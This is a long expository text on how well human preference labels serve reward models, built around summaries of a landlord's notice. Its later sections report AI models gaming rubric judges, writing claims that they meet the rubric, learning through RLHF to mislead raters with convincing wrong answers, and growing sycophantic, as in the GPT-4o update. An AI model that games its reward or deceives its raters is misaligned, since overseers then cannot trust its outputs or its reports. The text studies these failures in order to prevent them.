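3. Have three of the usual raters label each pair in the usual way, from −3 (A is much better) to +3 (B is much better), and average their labels.
4. Show each summary, without the notice, to ten people who have rented a home. They answer the advisers' three questions and get a mark out of 3. Nobody sees both summaries of the same notice.
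5. For each pair, subtract A's average mark from B's, and correlate this difference with the raters' average label.

The study needs 4,000 readings, or about 200 hours if each takes three minutes. The advisers' answers matter because readers can understand a summary and still be misled by it. Someone who reads response C and plans to stay past 30 April gets full marks only if C is right about the law.

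The team should decide in advance what would count as failure, such as a 95% confidence interval for the correlation that lies entirely below .30. With 200 pairs, labels with a correlation of .10 would fail because the interval would run from about −.04 to .24, while labels with a correlation of .40 would pass because it would run from about .28 to .51.

Before blaming the raters for a low result, the team should check that the marks are reliable, by splitting the readers into two halves and seeing whether both rank the summaries similarly. It should also check that the summaries differ enough in quality, because even perfect labels would have little to predict if nearly all the summaries were excellent. If both checks pass, the team can look for what the labels do measure. Labels that correlate .10 with readers' understanding and .60 with the difference in length would be hard to defend.

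The labels could have a good overall correlation and still often favour summaries with the most serious mistake. Suppose that in 30 of the 200 pairs only one summary has a wrong date, and that raters prefer the correct summary in just 12 of them, or 40%, with an interval from about 25% to 58%. Even at 58%, the labels would favour the correct summary only slightly more often than a coin toss would, so the team shouldn't use them to train a model that summarises notices for tenants.

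## Unstable opinions and real disagreement

A housing adviser can check whether a summary gives the right moving-out date, but nobody can look up how much sympathy a tenant ought to want. Employers find such questions easier because they may decide what counts as good work. If the tenants' advice line decides that advisers must ask about deadlines before offering comfort, it can train supervisors to rate calls by that rule, even if the supervisors would prefer something else. Developers sometimes want raters to follow a set rule too, but they often want preference labels to record what people themselves like. If a developer trains raters to prefer short answers, their labels can't show whether people already preferred them.

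Some disagreement between raters is therefore worth keeping. But raters can also disagree because they have no opinion or because they understood the question differently.

### Three causes of disagreement

Suppose two summaries of the landlord's notice both give the date as 30 April, and one adds kind words about moving house. Half the raters choose each summary. Some don't care either way and would choose differently tomorrow. Some take "better summary" to mean the one that sticks to the notice, while others take it to mean the one that helps a frightened tenant more. The rest understand the question the same way but differ about whether they want sympathy from a machine. The labels don't show which of these reasons led to a rater's choice.

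| Cause | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No settled opinion | The same rater answers differently when the item comes back | Offer "no preference", and give the item little weight |
| Different readings of the question | Each rater is consistent, and the split shrinks when the team defines its terms | Reword the question or divide it in two |
| Different values | Each rater is consistent, and the split survives a clearer question | Record the split, then choose a policy openly or let users choose |

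Using the wrong remedy can do harm. A personal reward model for someone who has no opinion will learn noise, and training people to abandon their values destroys the information the team was paying for.

Survey researchers have known about the first cause for decades. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse, in which people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Other opinions are real but depend on what comes to mind. One rater scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 out of 100, and then 54. The answer can be seen as balanced or evasive.

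### Asking the same person twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable opinions in two public datasets. In PRISM, people from 75 countries talked to language models and scored the responses. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100.

Neither dataset had planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues found them afterwards. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Identical prompts have a similarity of 1. The researchers accepted pairs above 0.90 in PRISM and 0.70 in PluriHarms as repeats, and called a rater inconsistent if the rater's two scores for a pair differed by at least 15 points.

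Raters were inconsistent on 136 of 683 candidate pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another saw two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and rated them 100 and 0, although the requests differed only in wording.

These examples are more convincing than the percentages. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, only 65 had identical responses, and only 44 of those also came from the same model. Where the responses differed, the rater may have had good reason to score them differently. A search in the appendix, using the same threshold on a much wider pool of PRISM pairs, found 54.9% inconsistent, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs count as repeats.

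The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues thought the two prompts in four of those pairs deserved different scores. On the three pairs they judged equivalent, about 29% of raters' scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. These are probably the fairest estimates, though three pairs is a tiny sample.

Ghafouri and colleagues also sorted the 44 exact repeats by cause, attributing 25 to having no opinion and 14 to opinions made up on the spot. They judged this partly by whether the content gave anyone a reason to have an opinion, so it is unsurprising that they put all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries in the no-opinion group.

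### The flipped harm verdicts

The paper claims that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This claim uses a different measure of inconsistency. For each rater, the researchers divided the variance of the scores within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance in random sets of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the theme made little difference to how much the scores varied.

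Raters above the median ratio gave harm scores 13.2 points lower, on average, than those below it. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful. The verdict differed from that of votes drawn from all raters on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. If so, removing the less consistent raters would have changed about 11% of verdicts.

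Even 11% would matter to a company that trains a safety filter on such votes. However, the ratio may penalise careful raters. Li and colleagues chose prompts at many levels of harm, so a rater's scores within a theme ought to vary. Someone who gives 90 to every privacy prompt gets a lower ratio than someone who distinguishes a question about how schools record grades from a request for pupils' personal details. Filtering on this ratio could therefore keep raters who react to the topic and remove those who read the request. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether filtering improves a reward model, and call this an open question.

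Raters' age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and psychological measures explained almost none of the variation in how consistent they were. In the study's model of the PluriHarms ratios, differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variation and differences between raters for about a tenth. A team would therefore do better to look for questions that produce unstable answers than to screen out particular kinds of people.

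### Planning the repeats

A new project can avoid most of these problems by planning its repeats in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters 5% to 8% of their items again, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. They want 15 to 20 repeats per rater, so at 5% each rater would need to label 300 to 400 items. In their example, the repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project.

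Mild preferences look unstable when raters judge the same pair twice. Suppose a rater would choose the sympathetic summary three times out of four. That rater's two answers would match only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), compared with 50% for coin tosses. But 100 such raters would still choose the sympathetic summary about 75 times, while 100 coin tosses would split about evenly. Deleting every label that changed on a repeat would throw away some of the information about which summary raters prefer.

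Repeating items also won't show whether raters interpret the question differently. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will still answer consistently. To find these differences, a team could show half its raters a reworded question, or interview 10 to 20 of them about how they understood the original.

### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) studied disagreement between raters using individual labels from two datasets. One was MultiPref, in which four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. The other was HelpSteer2, including the disputed labels that its creators had dropped.

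Raters preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even excluding pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. Weighted kappa was .268 for MultiPref and .389 for HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and judged why raters had disagreed, allowing for several causes per pair.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
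| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to answer or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues concluded that most disagreement reflects individual taste, not error. The table does make it hard to dismiss disagreement as carelessness. But they inferred the causes from the responses, without asking the raters or showing them the same pair again. A rater who prefers the long answer on Monday might prefer the short one on Tuesday. The study therefore shows what raters were probably reacting to, but not whether their opinions were stable.

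An AI judge chose a winner about as often in the disputed MultiPref pairs (73.8%) as in the pairs on which people agreed (73.1%). Choosing a winner when people disagree can penalise a model for following a reasonable policy. In 21 of the 50 prompts in the WildBench test that seemed most likely to divide people, the main issue was whether to answer or refuse, and the test's AI judge always preferred the response that answered.

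Later researchers have handled disagreement in the MultiPref labels in opposite ways. *RE-PO* (2025) treats part of it as noise. It estimates how reliable each of the 227 raters is, much as the Dawid-Skene method does, and reports that this produces better models. However, an AI judge scored those models, and its scores might favor the majority's preferences. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, discussed below, instead tries to predict how much people will disagree.

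### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

A team can avoid some of this confusion by deciding in advance whether raters should apply its rule or give their own view. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first prescriptive labelling and the second descriptive labelling. Disagreement in prescriptive labelling means that a rater made a mistake or the rule has a gap. In descriptive labelling, it may reflect real differences of opinion, so low agreement doesn't by itself mean the data are poor.

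To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people decide whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful.

| What raters received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their personal view | 73.9% | .20 |
| A request to apply criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | .78 |
| A request to apply criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | .15 |

The third group was told to apply a standard, but its members agreed no better than people giving their own opinions, and they disagreed about mostly the same posts. An instruction to choose the "more helpful" response, with a sentence of explanation, probably also produces opinions, which the developer may treat as applications of a rule.

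Detailed guidelines also let outsiders see the standard and object to it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guideline they used for each item. If two raters disagree, the team can then see whether they used different rules or read the same rule differently.

For the landlord's notice, the right kind of label depends on the question.

**When must the tenant leave?** This is a factual question, so raters should apply a rule. The team must first say whether it wants the date in the notice or the date the law allows, since response C showed that these can differ. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Hidden Consensus*. "When did Malaysia become independent?" could mean 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Once the team has decided what it is asking, a vote for 31 May is just a mistake.

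When raters see the prompt "My landlord has changed the locks. How do I get back in?", some will picture a tenant shut out of their home and others a burglar. The developer can't let the model's answer depend on which raters happened to see similar prompts, so it needs a rule for this safety question. Before writing the rule, it could run a descriptive survey that includes people whose landlords have locked them out and people who have been burgled. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing one belief to encode can ignore minority views if the people who hold them have no part in the choice.

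When raters judge whether the summary should include kind words, they should say what they would want for themselves, and nobody should train them to agree. If their opinions are stable and divided, the model could give the plain summary first and then offer more help.

### What each approach loses

If the team trained everyone to mark down sympathy, its labels could no longer show that any tenant wanted it. But if the team keeps every label, it also keeps the careless ones. Suppose 20% of raters choose between two summaries at random, and everyone else correctly chooses the one with the right date. The summary with the wrong date will get 10% of the votes, and nobody can tell from the totals whether those votes were careless or reflected a minority opinion.

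Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, provide some evidence for keeping disagreement. They trained models on toxicity ratings from people in the United States and Germany. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority vote. However, each response had about three ratings, so keeping them all may also have given the models more training examples.

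*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports the opposite problem, that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with conflicting preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text format. Both results could be right. Several toxicity ratings of the same response can show that it is borderline, while conflicting choices between long and short answers give a single reward model nothing consistent to learn.

Researchers can also easily read too much into varied answers. Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysians judge whether responses to locally relevant prompts were acceptable, with three responses per prompt and three people judging each. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so picking one winner would have discarded an acceptable alternative. But people accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting at random at that rate would have produced two or more majority-supported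 responses on about 80% of prompts. The written reasons are better evidence that people had different but sensible views.

### Whose opinions

Descriptive labelling is a survey, so its results depend on who takes part. Röttger and colleagues say that a representative picture of opinion on one item needs dozens, if not hundreds, of people from the relevant population. A team that wants to know what tenants want should therefore ask tenants, including some who have received such a notice, and use fewer items so that more people can label each one.

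Quotas for age, sex or politics are of limited help. In the study by Ali and colleagues, men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, so an all-male group would have given a misleading result. But chance-corrected agreement within each sex was only .38. In *PluriHarms*, demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variance in harm ratings, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Personalised models still predicted people's ratings better, which suggests that some differences are stable even though a list of traits doesn't capture them. Part of the improvement may come from some people using higher numbers than others.

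Another choice is whether to use expert or crowd raters. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the two groups in MultiPref on 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. If all four people came from one population that split 80 to 20 on every pair, the groups would choose opposite winners about 11% of the time, so this result doesn't prove that experts have different preferences. Three AI judges agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points, which is somewhat better evidence of a difference. Researchers who report that a judge agrees with humans should specify which group of raters they used.

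The six models in MultiPref ranked the same with either group. Jha estimates that with ten models, there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing place.

Even a perfect sample of people can only choose among the responses they are shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries. They found that the values in 21 models' English responses matched only 41% of people's preferences. When models generated four responses normally, the set included one that reflected traditional values, such as religious belief, only 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. Similarly, if both summaries of the notice are sympathetic, the labels can't show that some tenants want neither.

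### Predicting a range of views

Some reward models now predict both what people prefer on average and how divided they will be. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a model to give each response an average score and a spread. It predicted individual raters' choices correctly 66% of the time, about as well as an ordinary reward model. It had modest success at identifying disagreement. Given one disputed MultiPref pair and one that people agreed on, it picked out the disputed one about 62% of the time, while the ordinary model did slightly worse than guessing.

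Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, explain one reason spread is hard to learn from comparisons. As in Thurstone's law, the chance that A beats B depends on the gap between their average scores relative to their spreads. Doubling both the averages and the spreads leaves that chance unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the size of the spread. Two extra yes-or-no questions about each response, such as "Is it acceptable?" and "Is it excellent?", can determine it if the cutoffs for answering yes are set at known scores on the reward model's scale, such as −1 and 1.

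| Summary | Acceptable | Excellent | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84% | 16% | 0 | 1 |
| Sympathetic | 69% | 31% | 0 | 2 |

The spread is the distance between the two thresholds divided by the distance between the two percentages in Thurstone's units (84% is 1, 69% is 0.5, 31% is −0.5 and 16% is −1). The sympathetic summary's spread is 2/(0.5 + 0.5), or 2. The two summaries would split the vote evenly in a direct comparison, which wouldn't show that one of them divides people much more than the other.

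Fang and colleagues' model, given two quality labels per response, scored 80% on RewardBench after training on MultiPref, compared with 72% for an ordinary reward model. On a second test it scored 58%, and the ordinary model scored 59%. An AI judge produced the quality labels in this version, so some of the gain may come from the information those labels add about which answers are good, rather than from a better account of disagreement.

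*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a set of reward models whose preferences split in the same proportions as people's. If 70% of raters prefer the sympathetic summary, 70% of the reward models should too. Each reward model then trains its own version of the language model. This method doesn't require sorting raters into groups first. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) aims to match the spread of a single model's answers to the spread of values in a population.

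Reproducing the split doesn't settle which answer a particular tenant should get. A model that gave the sympathetic answer at random 70% of the time would often give it to the wrong people. Asking the tenant, or using what the tenant has already said, would be better. Matching the split would be even worse for the moving-out date. If careless raters gave 10% of the votes to 31 May, a model that matched the votes would give one tenant in ten the wrong date.

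## What changes when a model is trained on the scores

Most training pushes a model towards whatever scores highest, so a mistake that raters make occasionally can become something the model does all the time. A model that reproduced raters' votes exactly would make their mistakes only as often as they do. The closest parallel in hiring to a model trained for high scores is an applicant who tries to do well in the interview without being any better at the job.

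### Impression management

Psychologists call trying to influence how others see you impression management. Applicants talk up their achievements, agree with the interviewer, make excuses for failures or smile a lot. Some of this is useful to the employer, since an applicant who describes a real achievement well is giving true information, and a waiter needs to charm strangers quickly. Levashina and colleagues therefore distinguish honest impression management from the deceptive kind, in which applicants exaggerate or invent experience.

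These tactics are less effective in structured interviews. In a 2009 meta-analysis that Levashina and colleagues review, the correlation between verbal tactics and interview ratings was .27 in loosely structured interviews and .17 in highly structured ones. For nonverbal tactics such as smiling, the correlations were .40 and .30, respectively. Almost all applicants still use some tactic in structured interviews, though fewer do so when interviewing for a promotion, probably because their employer can easily check what they say.

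The evidence on outright faking is more limited. In one set of studies, most undergraduate applicants faked to some extent, though less in structured interviews. Inventing experience helped applicants in those studies but was associated with lower ratings in a mock-interview study.

Structured interviews are also easier to prepare for, because they use a small, fixed set of questions that applicants post online. In four studies, applicants got higher ratings when they knew what the interview was measuring. In one of those studies, the interview also became more reliable and valid. An applicant who knows that interviewers for the tenants' advice line care about deadlines may remember a real case in which they spotted one, or may just learn to mention deadlines in every answer.

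### A very large number of attempts

An applicant might have a few interviews a month and rarely sees the scores. A training run that generates eight responses to each of 50,000 prompts produces 400,000 scored responses. If confident wording raises the score, training will produce more of it, just as it will produce more correct dates if those do. This can happen without the model intending to mislead anyone.

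Personnel psychologists have a formula for what an employer gains by selecting on a score:

expected gain in quality = validity × score of the selected candidate

If scores follow a bell curve, the top scorer among 100 candidates is expected to score about 2.51 standard deviations above average. Structured interviews have an estimated validity of .42, so that person's expected job performance is .42 × 2.51, or about 1.05 standard deviations above average. With an unstructured interview, which has a validity of .19, expected performance is 0.48 standard deviations above average. An employer with 10 candidates and a structured interview can expect 0.65, so the better interview helps more here than having ten times as many candidates.

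The winning score of 2.51 greatly overstates the winner's ability, because the top scorer is usually lucky as well as able. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive an equivalent result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* for reward models whose scores are true quality plus independent random error. If this kind of error were the only problem, choosing from more responses would always help, though by less and less.

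The formula assumes that the relationship between score and quality is the same at every score. Researchers estimate validity from ordinary applicants, and nobody knows whether it holds for a score that only one response in 100,000 would reach. Suppose one summary in 10,000 includes the sentence "I have checked every date against your notice", and the reward model always gives such summaries a score of 6, although they are one standard deviation worse than average. A validation study with 200 summaries would probably include none of them, and its validity estimate would be .42.

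| Responses to choose from | Expected quality by the formula | Expected quality with the rare sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | 1.36 | 1.14 |
| 10,000 | 1.62 | −0.04 |
| 100,000 | 1.84 | −1.00 |

The reward model is the same in every row. It is useful for choosing among 100 responses but harmful for choosing among 100,000, because the larger set almost certainly includes the sentence.

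### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured this effect with GPT-3 models. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the truth instead. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then used these to pick the best of up to 60,000 responses or to train a model by reinforcement learning. With more selection or training, the smaller reward models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

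For picking the best of a set, the true score closely followed

true score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

where *d* measures how far the selected responses have moved from what the model would normally write, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks when *d* is α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more labels gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance.

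The labels in this experiment contained no random errors, since the large reward model always chose the response it scored higher. The true score still fell, so perfect agreement between raters wouldn't prevent over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that training produces responses unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were better in the original data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

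Collecting fresh labels on the model's new responses should delay the fall in response quality, just as new interview questions help once the old ones have leaked. Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train a model directly on preference labels, and correcting for length didn't prevent it.

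### Models trained on rubrics

A rubric might protect against reward hacking because it specifies what the judge should reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical and science questions. They trained a small model on rubric scores from either a weak or a strong AI judge, and used three leading models to check the judge's verdicts.

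With the weak judge, the medical scores rose sharply, but a growing share of the new credit was undeserved. All three checkers rejected 39% of the newly credited items, weighted by points, early in training and 65% by the end. Typically, the judge had given credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement or for something the response only implied. With the strong judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

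Some problems remained even with the strong judge. The three checkers preferred the trained model's medical responses to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

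The rubrics may explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded responses for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or avoiding something bad. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether changing the balance would help, and they trained only once with each combination of judge and subject. Still, the explanation fits what employers know about deficient criteria. An omission that does little harm when people score ordinary responses can do much more when training favors responses that exploit it.

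The tenancy rubric has a weakness of this kind. It gives 10 points for 30 April and takes away 8 for a wrong date, so a summary that gives both 30 April and 31 May as moving-out dates scores 2 points more than one that gives no date. Few people would write such a summary, so raters might never notice the problem, but a model trained on the scores could learn to do so. The team should make the penalty larger than the reward, or give credit only if 30 April is the sole moving-out date.

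Models can also learn something much like self-promotion. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), responses increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the explanation it required. At one checkpoint, all eight responses got full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the scores no longer distinguished between responses to those prompts. The researchers rescored responses with a judge that had to quote the text supporting each rubric item about content, much as an interviewer asks an applicant for an example.

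Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in an AI judge to see when a model begins to exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of scoring errors in training, describes an experiment with eight planted biases, six of which models exploited after 68 to 478 training steps. A developer that checks only the first few responses could easily miss the exploitation.

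Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some rubric items at each training step, which is like varying interview questions so nobody can memorise the answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. Dropping items can't add a requirement that nobody wrote down, though a separate overall judgement might reveal it.

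### Wrong answers that convince people

People can catch some of what an automated score rewards by mistake, but training a model on the score can make this harder. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on general preference votes from Arena. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because the raters also tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

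Raters then judged whether responses were correct, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Training the model made raters approve more of its responses, by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points for answers and 14.3 for programs, but hardly improved correctness. The table shows how often raters approved wrong responses on items the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
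|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters spent at least as long on the trained model's responses, so they weren't careless. But the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test a rater wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong responses misled people far less often. The models were small by current standards and the raters had little time, so the size of the effect may differ today.

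The study already used several hiring practices. The raters had done warm-up examples, didn't know which model had written a response, and earned more for correct decisions. More raters might have made things worse, because majority voting helps only when a typical rater is more likely to be right than wrong. If each rater independently has a 41% chance of approving a wrong answer, a majority of three will approve it 37% of the time. If each has a 65% chance, the majority will approve it 72% of the time.

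The right kind of structure could have helped more. Raters could look for evidence in the passage before reading the model's argument, as Tang and colleagues' annotators did with summaries. For programs, the team could use a long, fixed set of tests, as an employer asks every applicant the same demanding questions. The original benchmark had 34 tests per problem on average, while raters in the study often wrote only three to five for the faulty programs. Wen and colleagues didn't try either change with their raters, but both would make raters less likely to mistake a good argument or tidy output for a correct answer.

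A team should also repeat its validation study after training, because raters who catch 59% of the original model's wrong answers may catch only 35% of the trained model's. Check items from before training wouldn't show this drop.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and validate their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI began removing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping such sycophancy in check. This early assessment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

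Most of the tests before release had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the model because of the good results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The experts' impression was right and the numbers were wrong, but that is not a reason to reject formulas, because a formula can combine only what someone has measured. The main failure was that nobody had built a test for sycophancy, even though OpenAI's written standard for model behaviour already discouraged it. An employer makes the same mistake if it lists honesty in the job description and never asks about it. The experts' doubts were also a sign that the tests were deficient, and a fixed rule could have required someone to investigate those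 doubts before release.

The timing of the ratings mattered too. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admits that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users usually rate a reply before they can know whether the advice was good, and their message may contain the mistaken belief that the model should have corrected.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a mild preference for agreement can grow during training. Suppose a tenant wrongly thinks that the notice can be ignored, and a fifth of the model's replies agree before training. If raters choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one 60% of the time, and nothing else affects the scores, training multiplies the odds of agreement by (60/40)^β, where β is how strongly the training favours high scores. With the raters' preference fixed at 60%, the share of replies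 that agree with the tenant rises to 27% when β is 1, 65% when it is 5, and 94% when it is 10.

Shapira and colleagues tested how common such a bias is by giving public reward models prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous reply. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, replies that went along with the user's mistake scored higher on average than replies that didn't. Picking the highest-scoring of many replies made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. So whether pressure to score well is harmful depends on which replies score highest.

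They also conjecture that training on labels from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophancy than training on labels from independent raters. A user who holds a mistaken belief is likely to prefer a reply that shares it. Similarly, few employers would give an interviewer's score more weight because the applicant had flattered the interviewer. Using independent raters wouldn't remove the problem, because they may share a common misconception or prefer supportive replies.

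### Raters who know less than the model

An independent rater can correct a tenant's mistake only if the rater knows it is a mistake. As models improve, they will increasingly write things that most raters can't check. Employers face a milder version of this problem when a manager who can't judge the technical answers has to choose a surgeon or a specialist engineer. They rely instead on qualifications, references, work samples and a record of results.

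Voudouris and colleagues list how weaker systems can supervise stronger ones among the central questions for alignment research. UK AISI describes several ways to help raters, most of which try to turn a question they can't answer into easier ones they can. Raters might question the model before judging its answer, or get help from other AI models that, like the raters, are less expert than it. UK AISI also asks whether giving raters more time would improve training enough to make up for collecting fewer labels.

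In another proposal, called debate, two copies of the model argue and a rater decides which is right. One copy might defend response C's claim that the landlord's notice was too short to be valid, and the other might point out that the law requires two months only for some tenancies. The rater then has to check what kind of tenancy this is, and that is much easier than knowing housing law.

UK AISI describes early debate experiments in which dishonest human debaters could win by using ambiguous language or long arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Researchers proposed cross-examination to deal with the ambiguity, but some later experiments left it out. Theoretical results describe when a newer kind of debate can avoid the problem with long arguments, but UK AISI's agenda lists testing it with people as future work.

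Software that looks for deception inside the model can't yet replace these methods. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that had almost perfectly identified faulty code from a model deliberately trained to write it. The detector did little better than guessing on programs from their own model, whose misleading behaviour had emerged from ordinary training.

### Random errors and shared bias

Because a model learns from many labels, each label doesn't need to be very accurate if the errors are random. Suppose careful raters would prefer A to B 80% of the time, and one label in five is then reversed at random. A still wins 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The difference between the scores shrinks, but A stays ahead, and more labels will make its lead clearer.

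Experiments with automatic scoring mostly support this. Gupta and Joshi report one in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions. The model's accuracy still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. A consistent error did far more damage in another experiment, where wrong answers earned a reward if they contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without this loophole.

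*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) provides some similar evidence for preference labels. It replaced some of the labels used to train a reward model with random ones. When a quarter of the labels were random, the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench was 80.4%, close to the result with the original labels, and it fell to 75.7% when half were random. The experiment tested only how well the reward model chose between responses, not what happened to a model trained on its scores.

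Random errors can still harm training. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, one model collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, and others finished training with lower accuracy. Developers also need more labels when raters make random errors. If raters are right 70% of the time, measuring a small preference as precisely as with perfect raters takes about six times as many labels (1/(0.7 − 0.3)² ≈ 6). With a fixed budget, the reward model therefore gets less information, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer labels led to worse results.

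Real errors are also rarely random. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), one of the more reassuring studies, drew new errors each time a prompt came up, and notes that this doesn't represent a judge that keeps making the same errors. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that real errors are often systematic. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that errors in preference labels are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts.

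Which group of raters a developer should want depends on whether their errors are random or come from a shared bias. Suppose one team picks the better summary 70% of the time on every kind of pair, with random errors. A second team always picks the better summary, except in the 10% of pairs where the worse summary confidently states a wrong date. In those pairs, every member picks the worse summary.

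| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 70% | 90% |
| Agreement between two raters | 58% | 100% |
| What a reward model learns about confident wrong dates | They are worse | They are better |

The second team is clearly preferable for choosing between two finished summaries. But the first may be safer for training if the developer can afford enough labels, because training with the second team's reward model encourages confident wrong dates.

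The second team's labels are still useful if the developer can find and correct the blind spot. The developer should have a housing adviser check the dates in the highest-scoring summaries from each stage of training against the notices. A random sample might contain few confident wrong dates at first, but if the reward model favours them, they will become more common among the highest-scoring summaries. Retraining the raters to agree more would not help, because they already agree completely.
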